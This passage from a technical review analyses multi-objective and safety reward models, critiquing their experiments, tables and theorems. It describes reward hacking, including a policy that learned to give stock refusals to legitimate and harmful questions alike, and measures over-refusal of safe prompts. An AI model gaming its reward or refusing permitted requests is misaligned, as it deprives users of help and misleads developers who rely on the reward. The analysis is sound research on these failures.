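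Zhang and colleagues argue that GRM is unstable because writing text and scoring it are conflicting objectives. They varied the weight of the second loss relative to the first from 0.01 to 10. GRM averaged between about 45 and 65 on RewardBench, below the preference-only model at every weight. SMORM's two heads beat their specialists at most weights. The attribute head fell slightly behind its specialist when the attribute loss had a weight of 0.01, and the preference head fell slightly behind when that weight was 10.

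This is good evidence that SMORM doesn't need careful tuning, but the test puts GRM at a disadvantage because most of the settings tested are far outside the range for which GRM was designed. GRM's text-generation loss is much larger than its preference loss. It equals −log σ(β log p), where p is the probability of the whole response and β is 0.1. For a response of 200 words or word fragments, log p might be −200, which gives a loss of 20, while a preference pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. At the standard α of 0.01, the two terms contribute 0.20 and 0.68, but with equal weights the text-generation term is about 29 times as large as the preference term.

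The result at the lowest weight is harder to explain. A ratio of 0.01 is almost the same as the standard α, and in Zhang and colleagues' own main comparison, three of the four Gemma-based GRM versions beat the preference-only model with the smaller datasets.

### Reward hacking as a test

To test what happens when a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes, which benchmark accuracy can't show, researchers use that model, the proxy, to train a policy or select responses. They then score the results with a stronger reward model, the gold model. Reward hacking has begun when the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

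Zhang and colleagues used Gemma 2B as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, as the gold model. They ran PPO with the KL penalty set to zero, so the policy faced no penalty for moving away from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, they increased n from 1 to 405. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy's usual ones is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5 at n = 405.

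In the first setting, the proxies were trained on 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which was also the source of the policy's prompts. When the policy was trained with PPO on the preference-only proxy, its gold score rose slowly and then fell. With GRM, the gold score rose quickly and then fell, although Yang and colleagues had found a steady rise in their own PPO tests. With SMORM-F and SMORM-M, it rose throughout training.

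In the second setting, the proxies were trained on Skywork80K, a different preference dataset, so the policy's prompts were less familiar to them. This setting includes the fairest test of sharing, because one baseline combined the scores of separate preference and attribute models that together had both of SMORM's datasets. With Gemma proxies, this baseline steadily improved the gold score under PPO, but it did worse than the preference model alone in best-of-n sampling because the weak attribute model made the combined score less reliable. SMORM did better than this baseline in both tests. With Mistral proxies, neither the preference-only model nor GRM showed clear signs of reward hacking, but SMORM still did best.

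Zhang and colleagues also compared the policies' responses on five attributes, using ratings from the attribute head of a trained SMORM. With the preference-only proxy, responses became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent, while with SMORM-F all five attributes improved. However, these ratings are not an independent check on a policy trained with the same method.

GPT-4o provided a more independent check by comparing the policies' responses to 500 prompts from Unified-Feedback. In the smaller data setting, it chose the SMORM-F policy's response over the preference-only policy's in 75.7% of cases and over the GRM policy's in 69.5%. In the larger setting, it chose the SMORM-F response over the preference-only response in 71.3% of cases and over the GRM response in 65.7%.

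GPT-4o's instructions listed harmlessness as only one of several qualities to consider when giving a single score, and the gold model also gives one overall score. Neither score measures how often a policy answers dangerous requests or refuses harmless ones. If only 20 of the 500 prompts were dangerous, a policy could answer all 20 and still win three quarters of the comparisons by writing better responses to the rest.

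## Ten safety rules with one head each

A plain mean of SMORM's attribute scores gives verbosity as much influence as correctness, and a model with ten safety heads has the same problem on a larger scale. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) address it in *ENCORE*, which they released as a preprint in March 2025 and presented at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2026. Their model is the ten-rule example of separate heads used earlier. *ENCORE* proposes a simple way to set the aggregation weights, giving a rule less weight the more evenly its ratings spread over the scale.

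### From ratings to weights

With GPT-4's help, the team chose ten safety rules from a pool of 100. One concerns whether a response stereotypes people by race, gender or sexual orientation. The training data consists of about 70,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama 3 70B rated both responses in every pair under all ten rules, for a total of about 1.4 million ratings.

Li and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with ten outputs to reproduce these ratings by regression. They started from Skywork-Reward, a published reward model with the same architecture, rather than from the plain language model.

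To set the aggregation weights, they calculate the entropy of each rule's ratings:

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of responses that received a given rating and the sum runs over all the ratings in use. If every response gets the same rating, H is 0. If five ratings are equally common, H is log 5, or 1.61. The weight of rule k is

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ),

where τ is a temperature, set to 2 by default. With two rules whose entropies are 1 and 3, the exponentials are 0.61 and 0.22, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A response that scores 0.9 under the first rule and 0.4 under the second gets a reward of 0.77, compared with 0.65 under equal weights. Raising τ to 10 brings the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, and lowering it to 0.5 gives the first rule 98% of the weight.

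Real weights will usually differ less than in this example. A rule with n possible ratings has an entropy of at most log n, so at the default temperature no rule can have more than √n times the weight of another. On a five-point scale the limit is 2.2 times, and an entropy of 3 requires at least 21 different ratings. Unless the rating scale is very fine, ENCORE is a mild correction to the plain mean.

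### The correlation behind the method

The case for using entropy is mainly empirical. For each rule, Li and colleagues measured how often the ratings favored the response that people preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. The researchers suggest that a rule with nearly uniform ratings works much like random guessing.

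These correlations are strong, but each is based on only ten points, so a measured value of −0.84 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.45 to −0.96. All three figures also come from the same ten rules and the same rating model, so they aren't independent confirmations. However, the team found the pattern again with a smaller rating model, Llama 3 8B, on a larger set of HH-RLHF data.

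Since both datasets include human preferences, a developer could weight each rule by its measured accuracy instead of its entropy. Entropy is more useful when a model has rated the responses but nobody has compared them. The main experiments don't include fixed weights based on accuracy, so it is unclear how the two methods compare.

### Where the safety gains come from

Li and colleagues tested their models on the safety section of RewardBench. The next table separates three groups: the Do Not Answer questions, the other pairs in which refusing is right, and the safe XSTest prompts.

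| Reward model | Do Not Answer | Other refusal pairs | Safe XSTest prompts | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head, default starting weights | 84.5% | 97.2% | 13.6% | 66.6% |
| Single head, Skywork starting weights | 80.8% | 99.4% | 60.0% | 82.7% |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 79.4% | 98.6% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Ten heads, learned gating | 77.2% | 98.3% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| Ten heads, ENCORE | 91.9% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

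The first model behaves almost like a scorer that always ranks the refusal higher, which would get 66.2%. That makes it a poor baseline for a new method, so the single-head model that also started from Skywork is the fairer comparison.

Ten equally weighted heads score 2.8 points higher than the single-head model, and the whole gain comes from safe prompts. The ten heads got 26 more safe prompts right and five fewer refusal pairs. However, the single-head model was trained on the human preferences and the ten heads on Llama 3 70B's ratings, so the labels changed along with the architecture. Training a single head on the average of the ten ratings would show which change mattered.

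Switching from equal weights to ENCORE adds 3.0 points, or 22 more correct pairs. Seventeen of them are Do Not Answer questions and five are safe prompts. The other refusal pairs had little room to improve, because equal weights already got nearly all of them right.

The pattern changed when Li and colleagues started from FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. ENCORE raised accuracy from 84.5% to 90.4% on Do Not Answer and from 42.0% to 68.8% on safe prompts. (The published safety scores for this test are 77.7 for equal weights and 83.1 for ENCORE, but weighting the published subset scores by the number of pairs gives 76.8 and 87.3.) Randomly drawn weights also beat equal weights in this setting, with a score of 80.6. ENCORE helped with both backbones, but its effect on over-refusal was 2.0 points with the first and 26.8 with the second. The entropies alone could not have predicted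 which kind of error would shrink.

### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to penalise entropy. According to their theorem, if a developer learned the aggregation weights by gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss, starting near zero, a "maximally entropic" rule would receive almost no gradient, so its weight would stay small.

The theorem defines such a rule as one that does not rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones. Gradient descent will ignore a rule like that, whatever its entropy. But the theorem assumes that high entropy makes a rule uninformative, which is the claim that needed proof. A remark in the conference version extends the result to rules that are partly noise and describes entropy as a smooth proxy for informativeness, but it makes the same assumption.

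Entropy depends only on how common each rating is, whereas accuracy depends on which response in a pair gets the higher rating. For example, the ratings under a rule might be 2 and 1 in half of the pairs and 4 and 3 in the other half, with the preferred response always rated higher. All four ratings are then equally common, so the entropy is as high as it can be on a four-point scale, even though the rule's accuracy is 100%.

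Low entropy doesn't guarantee quality either. If a rule gives every response the same rating, it adds the same amount to both scores and cannot affect their order. Gradient descent would leave its weight where it started, but ENCORE gives it the largest weight. This wouldn't change any ranking, but it would shrink the score differences between responses, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger under PPO.

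The more worrying case is a rule that responses seldom break. Suppose 1% of responses break a rule against giving instructions for weapons, and 50% break a rule about politeness. With ratings of 0 and 1, the entropies are 0.06 and 0.69, and ENCORE's weights for the two rules are 0.58 and 0.42. Giving the weapons rule more weight seems right, but it gets that weight only because violations are rare, so a trivial rule that 1% of responses break would get the same weight.

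The Bradley–Terry loss would give these rules different weights. If people choose the compliant response in 95% of the pairs where only one response follows the weapons rule, the best weight for that rule on its own is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If the figure for politeness is 70%, its weight is 0.85, and a trivial rule on which people are evenly split gets a weight of 0. Even these weights measure only how reliably a rule predicts people's choices, and a developer might reasonably want a rare but catastrophic violation to count for more.

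ENCORE also treats each rule separately. Two rules with nearly the same meaning would have similar ratings and similar entropies, so together they would count about twice as much as either one alone.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

ENCORE uses the same weights for every prompt, but weights that suit requests for private information, as in the email example, may be wrong for ordinary questions. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a model that sets the weights separately for each prompt. It has 19 heads and a gating network that takes the backbone's vector for the prompt and outputs a non-negative weight for each head. The weights add up to 1.

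The gate takes only the prompt as input, so it applies the same weights to both responses. It can learn to give safety more weight for a question about explosives than for a maths problem. But ArmoRM has only one safety head, trained on about 30,000 yes-or-no labels from BeaverTails, so the gate can raise or lower the weight of safety as a whole but can't give privacy violations and insults separate weights.

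Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias that nearly all the heads share. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM's backbone comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and stays frozen throughout training. Wang and colleagues first fit the 19 heads by linear regression, which needs only a CPU once the vectors are saved, and then train the gate on roughly a million preference pairs. As in the second stage of SafeAtlas-VL, the frozen backbone prevents both interference and positive transfer between the heads.

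On RewardBench, ArmoRM raised its starting model's safety score from 87.8 to 92.2 and its overall score from 83.6 to 89.0. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the heads and the gate together, but their comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights. The additional ratings and preference pairs may also explain part of the gain.

Experiments with other models give mixed evidence on whether a gate helps. In SMORM, a gate trained on preference pairs did much better than a plain mean. In ENCORE's safety test, a gate scored only 0.5 points higher than equal weights, a difference of four pairs. The results probably differ because SMORM's attributes include verbosity and complexity, which a plain mean rewards even when they don't improve the response, while the ten safety rules mostly favour the same responses. Li and colleagues object that a gate needs extra training data and makes the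 importance of each rule harder to see. The first objection is weaker in their setting, where every pair already had a human preference label.

Named heads can also make a reward model seem more transparent than it is. The LessWrong post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* reports that 17 or 18 of ArmoRM's 19 heads predicted human judgements better than chance on RewardBench and HelpSteer2, but only one did on HH-RLHF. ENCORE's weights show how much each rule counts, but a developer would still need to check that each head measures its rule on the kind of data the model is meant for.

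*reward-lens* (2026) compares ArmoRM with a single-score Skywork model, layer by layer. In Skywork, the score difference between two responses typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, the halfway point came earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. The paper interprets this variation as a sign of the gated heads, although the two models also have different backbones and training data. Typical score differences were 4 to 10 units in Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, so a KL penalty tuned for one would be far too strong or too weak for the other.

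### Choosing rules for each pair

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses rules at an earlier stage, to create the preference labels. Its reward model, RAMO, has a single head. Li and two co-authors also worked on ENCORE, which draws its ten rules from the same pool of 100.

For each pair, the method selects the five rules under which the two responses' ratings differ most, with a bonus for rules whose wording is close to the prompt's topic. In the email example, the refusal might be rated 1.0 under a privacy rule and the informative answer 0.2, a gap of 0.8. An animal welfare rule would have a gap near zero, so the method would leave it out.

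Rating every response under 100 rules takes a lot of compute, so the team did it once, for 63,000 pairs. They then trained the Rule Adapter, a classifier with 3 billion weights, to predict which five rules to use. For each new pair, the adapter picks the rules, Llama 3 70B rates both responses under them, and the response with the higher average rating is labelled as preferred. RAMO started from Skywork and trained on only 1,000 pairs labelled this way.

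This selection is close to the opposite of ENCORE's weighting. Rules with widely spread ratings tend to have large gaps, so the adapter will often pick rules that ENCORE would penalise. The selection also treats rare violations more sensibly, since the weapons rule would be irrelevant to most pairs but would have a gap of 1 whenever exactly one response broke it.

However, the theory behind it has a similar weakness. Li, Gao and colleagues prove that choosing the largest gaps gives the most information about the true preference, but they assume that a rule with gap d is right with probability σ(d). A gap of 0.8 would then mean a 69% chance of being right, and no gap would mean 50%. A rule whose ratings are mostly noise will often have large gaps too, and the method will select it for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues suggest adding an entropy penalty to the selection, which might help with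 such rules, but they didn't test the combination.

RAMO scored 95.1 on RewardBench safety, compared with 92.7 for the Skywork model it started from. Here too, the largest gain was on Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 91.2%. Accuracy on safe XSTest prompts fell from 96.4% to 93.2%. Weighting the refusal and answer groups equally reduces the overall improvement from 2.4 points to about 1.1.

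The team also trained models on labels from other selections of rules. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9, five random rules per pair gave 93.3, and letting GPT-4 choose five gave 92.8. When GPT-4 labelled the pairs without rules, the score was 93.4. The adapter scored 1.2 points higher than using all the rules, a difference of nine pairs. It gained 13 pairs on Do Not Answer and lost six on safe prompts, with smaller changes elsewhere.

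Li, Gao and colleagues also replaced the human labels on samples of HH-RLHF with labels from their method. With 5,000 pairs, reward models trained on the new labels had an average safety score of 93.7 over two runs, compared with 91.2 for those trained on the human labels. Accuracy on safe prompts was again lower with the new labels, at 89.6% compared with 94.0%. The rule-based labels seem to make reward models somewhat more likely to favour refusals, which the overall score does not show.

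### The backbone under the ten heads

ENCORE's final score is 88.5, lower than the 92.7 that Li, Gao and colleagues list for Skywork before further training. Li and colleagues don't say which version of Skywork ENCORE used, so the starting score may have been slightly different. If it was the same version, training on 70,000 safety pairs lowered the reward model's score on this benchmark, and better aggregation recovered only part of the loss.

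The damage is concentrated in over-refusal. Skywork scored the answer higher on 96.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, while ENCORE did so on 72.4%. Over the same training, accuracy on refusal pairs rose from 90.8% to 96.7%. Results with human labels also show accuracy on safe prompts falling, from 95.8% after training on 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs to 94.0% after 5,000, and to 60.0% for ENCORE's single-head model, which was trained on all 70,000 pairs from the two datasets. The last figure comes from a different data mixture, but the drop is too large to dismiss. It looks like interference over time, in which training on new safety labels erodes a judgement the backbone had already learned.

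If all ten heads score a refusal above a good answer, aggregation weights can't fix the error, because any average of those scores with non-negative weights will also favor the refusal. Weighting helps only where the heads disagree and some of them are right. ArmoRM's gate has the same limit because it acts on fixed heads. RAMO selects rules before the reward model is trained, which changes the labels but not how the losses share the backbone. Mixing in pairs that reward answering harmless requests, or freezing the backbone, would address the problem more directly.

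ENCORE's experiments can't show whether its ten rules also interfere with one another. One baseline uses a single rule at a time and averages 76.4 on safety, but it takes that rule's head from a model trained on all ten. A more direct test would compare the joint model with a model trained only on one rule, for each rule in turn, on how well they predict that rule's ratings of held-out responses. This would show how much, if at all, joint training worsens the predictions, without involving the aggregation weights.

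## One score or separate heads when judgements conflict

ENCORE's ten heads and its single-head baseline were trained on different labels, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of the output structure. Two other studies compare output structures more directly, on judgements that often disagree. One trains on labels in which each disagreement has already been resolved, while the other keeps the conflicting labels in the data.

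### Labels that settle the conflict

In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models for a system that answers questions about images. Six models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o rated each one from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. GPT-4o also set each rating's weight for that question. A harmless question gets a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, an explicitly dangerous one gets the reverse, and three settings lie in between. The reward model is trained to predict the weighted sum of the two ratings.

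Suppose the informative answer in the email example is rated 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and a refusal with a short explanation is rated 0 and 1. If GPT-4o identifies a clear risk and assigns weights of 0.3 to helpfulness and 0.7 to harmlessness, the refusal's target is 0.7 and the answer's is −0.1. If the weights are reversed, the answer's target is 1.1 and the refusal's is 0.3. Each response has only one target, so a single score could match the labels perfectly, but the reward model has to infer from the question which weights apply.

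Wen and colleagues compare three designs on the same backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 7,853 preference pairs and 13,802 rated responses.

- **Single head.** One head predicts the weighted score. It trains together with the backbone on a Bradley–Terry loss for the pairs and a squared error for the rated responses, with equal loss weights.
- **Sequential heads.** One head predicts helpfulness, another predicts harmlessness, and a small final network turns their two scores into the weighted score. These parts train in two stages.
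- **Parallel heads.** Three heads predict helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score, and all of them train at once with the backbone. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the weighted score and the squared error to all three.

In the first stage of the sequential design, the backbone and the two rating heads learn from the ratings by squared error, while the final network stays frozen. In the second stage, the backbone and both rating heads are frozen and only the final network learns. Its loss combines

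−log σ(r₁ − r₂) and (r − s)².

Here r₁ and r₂ are the final scores of the preferred and rejected responses in a pair, r is the final score of a rated response, and s is its target. The team sampled two preference pairs for every rated response, so ranking had more influence than matching the exact target.

The next table gives accuracy on validation pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2.

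| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | – | – | 79.1% |
| Sequential heads | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Parallel heads | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The sequential model's drop in accuracy occurs mostly in the final network. On pairs that differ by at least 4, its two rating heads ranked 96.5% and 98.2% of pairs correctly, close to the parallel model's 98.2% for both. But its weighted score was right on only 86.8%, compared with 98.7% for the parallel model.

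The final network receives only two numbers and never sees the question. GPT-4o's instructions give a bare refusal −1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Its target is therefore −1 if the question was harmless and 0 if it was dangerous, but the final network gets the same input in both cases. (The ratings do give some hints, since only responses to sensitive questions can earn a harmlessness rating of 1 or 2.)

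This makes the experiment a poor test of freezing. ArmoRM also combines frozen heads, but its gate takes the backbone's vector for the prompt as input, so it can distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones. A sequential model with that extra input might have come much closer to the parallel one.

In both the single-head model and the parallel model, the head that predicts the weighted score receives the backbone's full vector. The parallel model's advantage must therefore come from also training the backbone on the separate ratings, unless the two models differed in data or tuning. A weighted score of 0 could belong to a dull answer to a harmless question or a bare refusal of a dangerous one, and the separate ratings help the backbone distinguish them.

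### Training a policy on each reward

Wen and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. They evaluated the results with GPT-4o.

The BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL columns give the percentage of comparisons that each policy won against the original model, with ties left out. MM-SafetyBench measures how often attacks succeed, so lower is better. SIUO combines images and questions that are harmless separately but risky together. It measures how many responses are safe and how many are effective, so it penalises simplistic refusals.

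| Policy | BeaverTails-V: helpful / harmless | SPA-VL: helpful / harmless | MM-SafetyBench: attacks that succeed | SIUO: effective / safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 48.8 | 92.2 / 38.8 |
| Single-head reward | 13.9 / 29.1 | 8.0 / 29.1 | 37.3 | 46.7 / 41.9 |
| Sequential reward | 51.4 / 52.6 | 38.4 / 48.3 | 48.5 | 95.8 / 39.2 |
| Parallel reward, full method | 62.7 / 67.9 | 87.2 / 87.9 | 31.7 | 95.2 / 63.5 |
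| Parallel reward, no preparatory training | 58.5 / 65.1 | 67.6 / 53.0 | 38.8 | 94.6 / 59.9 |

The policy trained on the single-head reward collapsed into giving stock refusals to harmful and legitimate questions alike. This is reward hacking, and contradictory labels did not cause it. The labels rate a bare refusal below a good answer to a harmless question and below a refusal that explains the danger of a harmful one. The reward model had learned these labels badly and scored stock refusals too high, so the policy learned to produce them.

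The collapse did not even make the policy reliably safe. Attacks still succeeded 37.3% of the time, whereas a policy that refused everything would stop nearly all of them. The policy's harmlessness win rates also fell to 29.1%, probably because the judge gave higher scores to thoughtful refusals.

### Did the three designs get equal treatment?

In the published comparison, the result for the parallel reward comes from the full method. Before reinforcement learning, that method trains the policy's image encoder to group pictures by risk and fine-tunes the model on good responses. Wen and colleagues do not state whether the other two policies had the same preparation.

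If they did not, the last row of the table is the fairer comparison. The parallel reward still beats the sequential one on six of the seven measures, but its lead in SPA-VL harmlessness shrinks from 39.6 points to 4.7. If they did, training with the sequential reward lowered the policy's SPA-VL scores well below the 70.5% for helpfulness and 65.3% for harmlessness that preparation alone had reached.

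It is also unclear whether all three designs were trained on the same data. Wen and colleagues replaced some of the rejected responses with formulaic outputs from a single-head model, to make the reward harder to hack. They describe the data for all three designs as identical, which implies that the single-head model in the comparison was also trained on these examples. But the examples had to come from an earlier single-head model. If that earlier model is the one in the comparison, only the other two designs were trained on examples of its characteristic failure.

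The two designs with rating heads also learned from more labels for each response, because the single head learned only from the weighted score. This advantage is legitimate, but it comes from the labels as much as from the architecture. The paper reports the learning rate and the number of passes through the data only for the parallel model.

Wen and colleagues also extend the Fisher information argument behind SMORM to offer a proof that parallel training has the lowest error. The sequential model in the proof keeps changing its shared weights in the second stage and moves away from the first-stage solution. In the experiment those weights are frozen, so the proof describes a different model from the one tested.

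The proof also assumes, not always correctly, that the weighted score's gradient agrees with the gradients of both ratings because the score is a weighted sum of the ratings. Suppose the harmlessness rating has the gradient (3, 1) and the helpfulness rating has the gradient (−2, 1). With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the weighted score's gradient is (−0.5, 1). Its inner product with the harmlessness gradient is −0.5, so the two gradients conflict.

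### One policy head for each objective

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep conflicting labels as they are and use each to train its own head. Their method, MAH-DPO, trains a policy instead of a reward model. The policy has one backbone and several heads, which are output layers that each turn the backbone's vector into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. For example, one head trains with DPO on helpfulness preferences and another on honesty preferences.

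Each head therefore has its own version of the quantity that DPO uses in place of a reward score, known as an implicit reward. For head i, the implicit reward of response y to prompt x is

rᵢ(x, y) = β log [πᵢ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where πᵢ is the probability under that head, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made one response 100 times more probable and another ten times less probable. Their rewards are 0.46 and −0.23, so the head assigns a probability of 0.67 to the first response being preferred. Another head can rank the same two responses the other way round.

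Researchers could test each head as a reward model by having it rank held-out pairs. Shen and colleagues instead had the policies write responses and scored these with separately trained reward models. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well the heads judge responses.

The policy heads are also far larger than those of a reward model. In a speed test, a second output layer added about 1 GB of memory, or roughly half a billion weights, while a typical linear reward head has a few thousand. Policy heads can therefore fit much more of a disagreement before the backbone has to change.

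### The conflict set

The preferences come from UltraFeedback, where helpfulness and honesty ratings mostly agree. Their correlation is 0.715 in the full evaluation set, but the two ratings give different preferred responses in 24.2% of samples. One prompt is a question about what Real Madrid's president thinks of Ronaldo's contract. With the helpfulness head, the response speculated about the player's future, whereas with the honesty head it kept to the supplied passage.

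Shen and colleagues built a harder set of 7,500 pairs in which the two preferences always disagree. The table gives helpfulness and honesty scores for the ordinary experiment and for this set.

| Model | Ordinary data: helpfulness / honesty | Conflict set: helpfulness / honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.580 / 0.304 | 0.580 / 0.304 |
| One head, pooled labels | 0.604 / 0.306 | 0.340 / 0.073 |
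| MODPO | 0.618 / 0.348 | 0.613 / 0.339 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.631 / 0.347 | 0.620 / 0.350 |
| Honesty head | 0.626 / 0.352 | 0.605 / 0.360 |
| All heads combined | 0.639 / 0.369 | 0.612 / 0.353 |

On the ordinary data, combining the heads worked better than any single head. On the conflict set, each specialised head was best at its own objective, and the combination fell between them. Real conflict should produce this pattern, though the two heads differ by only 0.015 and 0.010.

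The original model has exactly the same scores in both columns. The most likely explanation is that the team trained on the conflict pairs but tested on the usual prompts. If the test prompts did change, the original model's scores in the last column are not a valid baseline.

The pooled single head lost three quarters of the original honesty score. The contradictory labels that Shen and colleagues blame should not cause so large a drop on their own. When opposite labels balance, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0, which is where DPO starts, so the policy should have stayed roughly the same.

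MODPO, the method from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, also uses a single output layer, and its scores hardly fell. MAH-DPO combines its heads by averaging their outputs before converting them to probabilities. Because the heads are linear, this gives the same result as a single layer with averaged weights. A model with one output layer can therefore score 0.612 and 0.353, but pooled training did not produce one that did.

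One possible cause is that DPO depends only on the difference between two responses, so both can become less probable. The lost probability then moves to other text, which may be much worse. A poorly chosen learning rate could also contribute.

### Are the gradients really isolated?

Shen and colleagues write that MAH-DPO keeps a separate gradient pathway for each objective. This is true of the heads, but the backbone still receives the weighted sum of their gradients, as in any multi-head model. Shen and colleagues argue that conflict matters less in the backbone than in an output layer, because the backbone can learn features that support different behaviour in different heads.

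That flexibility is limited at first because all the heads begin as copies of one output layer with small random changes. Early in training, opposite labels on the same pair therefore push the backbone in largely opposite directions, much as they would with one head. The conflict can ease as the heads grow apart. The cosine between the two backbone gradients during training would show whether it does, but the paper does not report it.

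The scores also suggest that the heads share a great deal. On the conflict set, the helpfulness head learned to score less honest responses higher, but its honesty score still rose from 0.304 to 0.350, almost as high as the honesty head's 0.360. If the baseline is valid, much of the improvement probably reached both heads through the backbone, and completely isolating the heads would have prevented this positive transfer.

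A direct test of interference between objectives requires models trained on a single objective each. Shen and colleagues trained such models for another baseline, which averages the models' weights, but they report only the averaged model's scores.

They also trained a five-head model on mathematics and human values together, and it beat the original model on all five measures. The five-head model scored 0.859 for engaging maths explanations, compared with 0.873 for a model with only the two maths heads. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so any interference from the extra heads was small on this measure.

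Separate scores don't protect against bad results if the developer combines them badly. In another baseline, the team added three rewards with equal weights and trained a policy on the total with PPO. Helpfulness rose to 0.676, above the 0.639 of MAH-DPO's combined heads, but honesty fell to 0.292 and truthfulness fell from 0.189 to 0.146.

### Removing the conflict from the data

A different remedy is to filter the training data using Xu and colleagues' Reward Consistency, the criterion introduced earlier for identifying conflict. The filter keeps a pair only if each objective's reward model rates the preferred response at least as highly as the other. All the losses then favour the same response.

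The original email pair fails this test. A third response might withhold the private details but explain how to reach the person through a public contact page. If it scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.6 for helpfulness, and the refusal scores 0.9 and 0.2, the two form a consistent pair. Sampling more responses can therefore keep a difficult prompt in the data, as long as one of them serves both objectives.

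The filter keeps fewer pairs as objectives are added, because all of them must agree. With two objectives that disagree on 24.2% of pairs, it keeps about three quarters. Fifteen independent objectives would all agree on only about one pair in 16,000. Real objectives are correlated, but *STAGE* (2026) reports this problem with 15 of them. Strict filtering and further sampling limits left fewer than 2,000 training examples from 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each. The team had to pair responses from different models to restore the full 20,000.

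Filtering also removes the information that a reward model needs to make trade-offs. If one response is at least as good as the other on every objective, its total is at least as high under any non-negative weights. The remaining pairs therefore cannot show whether harmlessness should have a weight of 0.2 or 0.8. They also cannot train separate heads to differ, because both heads get the same label in every pair.

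Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, defend keeping some conflicting pairs. They train policies with a single output layer, for which the gradient from one pair is

(q − Y) × h.

Here q is the policy's implied probability that response A is better, Y is 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B, and the direction h is the same for every objective. At q = 0.5, opposite labels contribute −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel. At q = 0.9, they contribute −0.1 and +0.9, so the conflicting pair pulls an overconfident policy back towards q = 0.5, a correction that is lost if a filter deletes the pair.

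Their method, OGC-DPO, chooses which objective's label to collect for each pair of responses. It favours labels likely to contradict the policy's current preference and to change the policy in a direction that earlier labels for that objective have not covered. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with 1,800 labels, it produced the highest average reward for all three language models tested. With Llama-3.2-3B, the reward on the weaker of the two objectives was 7.66, compared with 3.79 for randomly chosen labels.

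Random selection also keeps conflicting pairs, so the comparison supports choosing labels carefully more than it supports keeping conflicts. However, in a separate analysis of conflicts, Vu and colleagues report that excluding all conflicting pairs can make alignment worse.

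## Classifying and ranking under a written safety policy

When a reward model has a separate head for each judgement, adding a safety rule means collecting ratings for it and training a new head. Jiang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and Meta, avoid this with the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), the model mentioned earlier that takes a written policy as part of its input. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. A separate model scores helpfulness, so CSRM's backbone only has to learn safety judgements.

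### Two losses on one score

CSRM is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its reward for a response y to a prompt x under a policy p comes from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe":

r(x, y, p) = log [P(safe) / P(unsafe)].

The classification loss is −log P(correct word). If the two words share all the probability, this equals −log σ(r) for a compliant response and −log σ(−r) for a violation, so the boundary between compliant and violating responses is at r = 0.

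The ranking loss compares the same conversation under a lenient and a strict policy:

−log σ(r(lenient) − r(strict) − m).

Here m is a margin, which the team set to 0 in its main experiments. The ranking data also includes 83,000 pairs of responses from the *Safe RLHF* dataset. In these pairs, the safer response takes the place of the lenient policy.

Suppose a response describes a bloody sword fight. A strict policy bans all blood, while a lenient one allows blood but bans severed limbs. If the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.2 under the strict policy and 0.6 under the lenient one, the rewards are −1.39 and 0.41. Both verdicts are correct, with classification losses of 0.22 and 0.51. The ranking loss is 0.15 without a margin and 0.37 with a margin of 1.

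Ranking adds information when both policies forbid a response. The classification loss then pushes the reward down under both policies, while the ranking loss keeps it higher under the lenient one. As in Safe RLHF's cost model, the two losses can conflict over how large the scores should be.

### Generating policies for training

Public safety datasets usually label responses under one fixed list of harms. A model can fit those labels without using the policy text, so Jiang and colleagues generate new policies for existing conversations.

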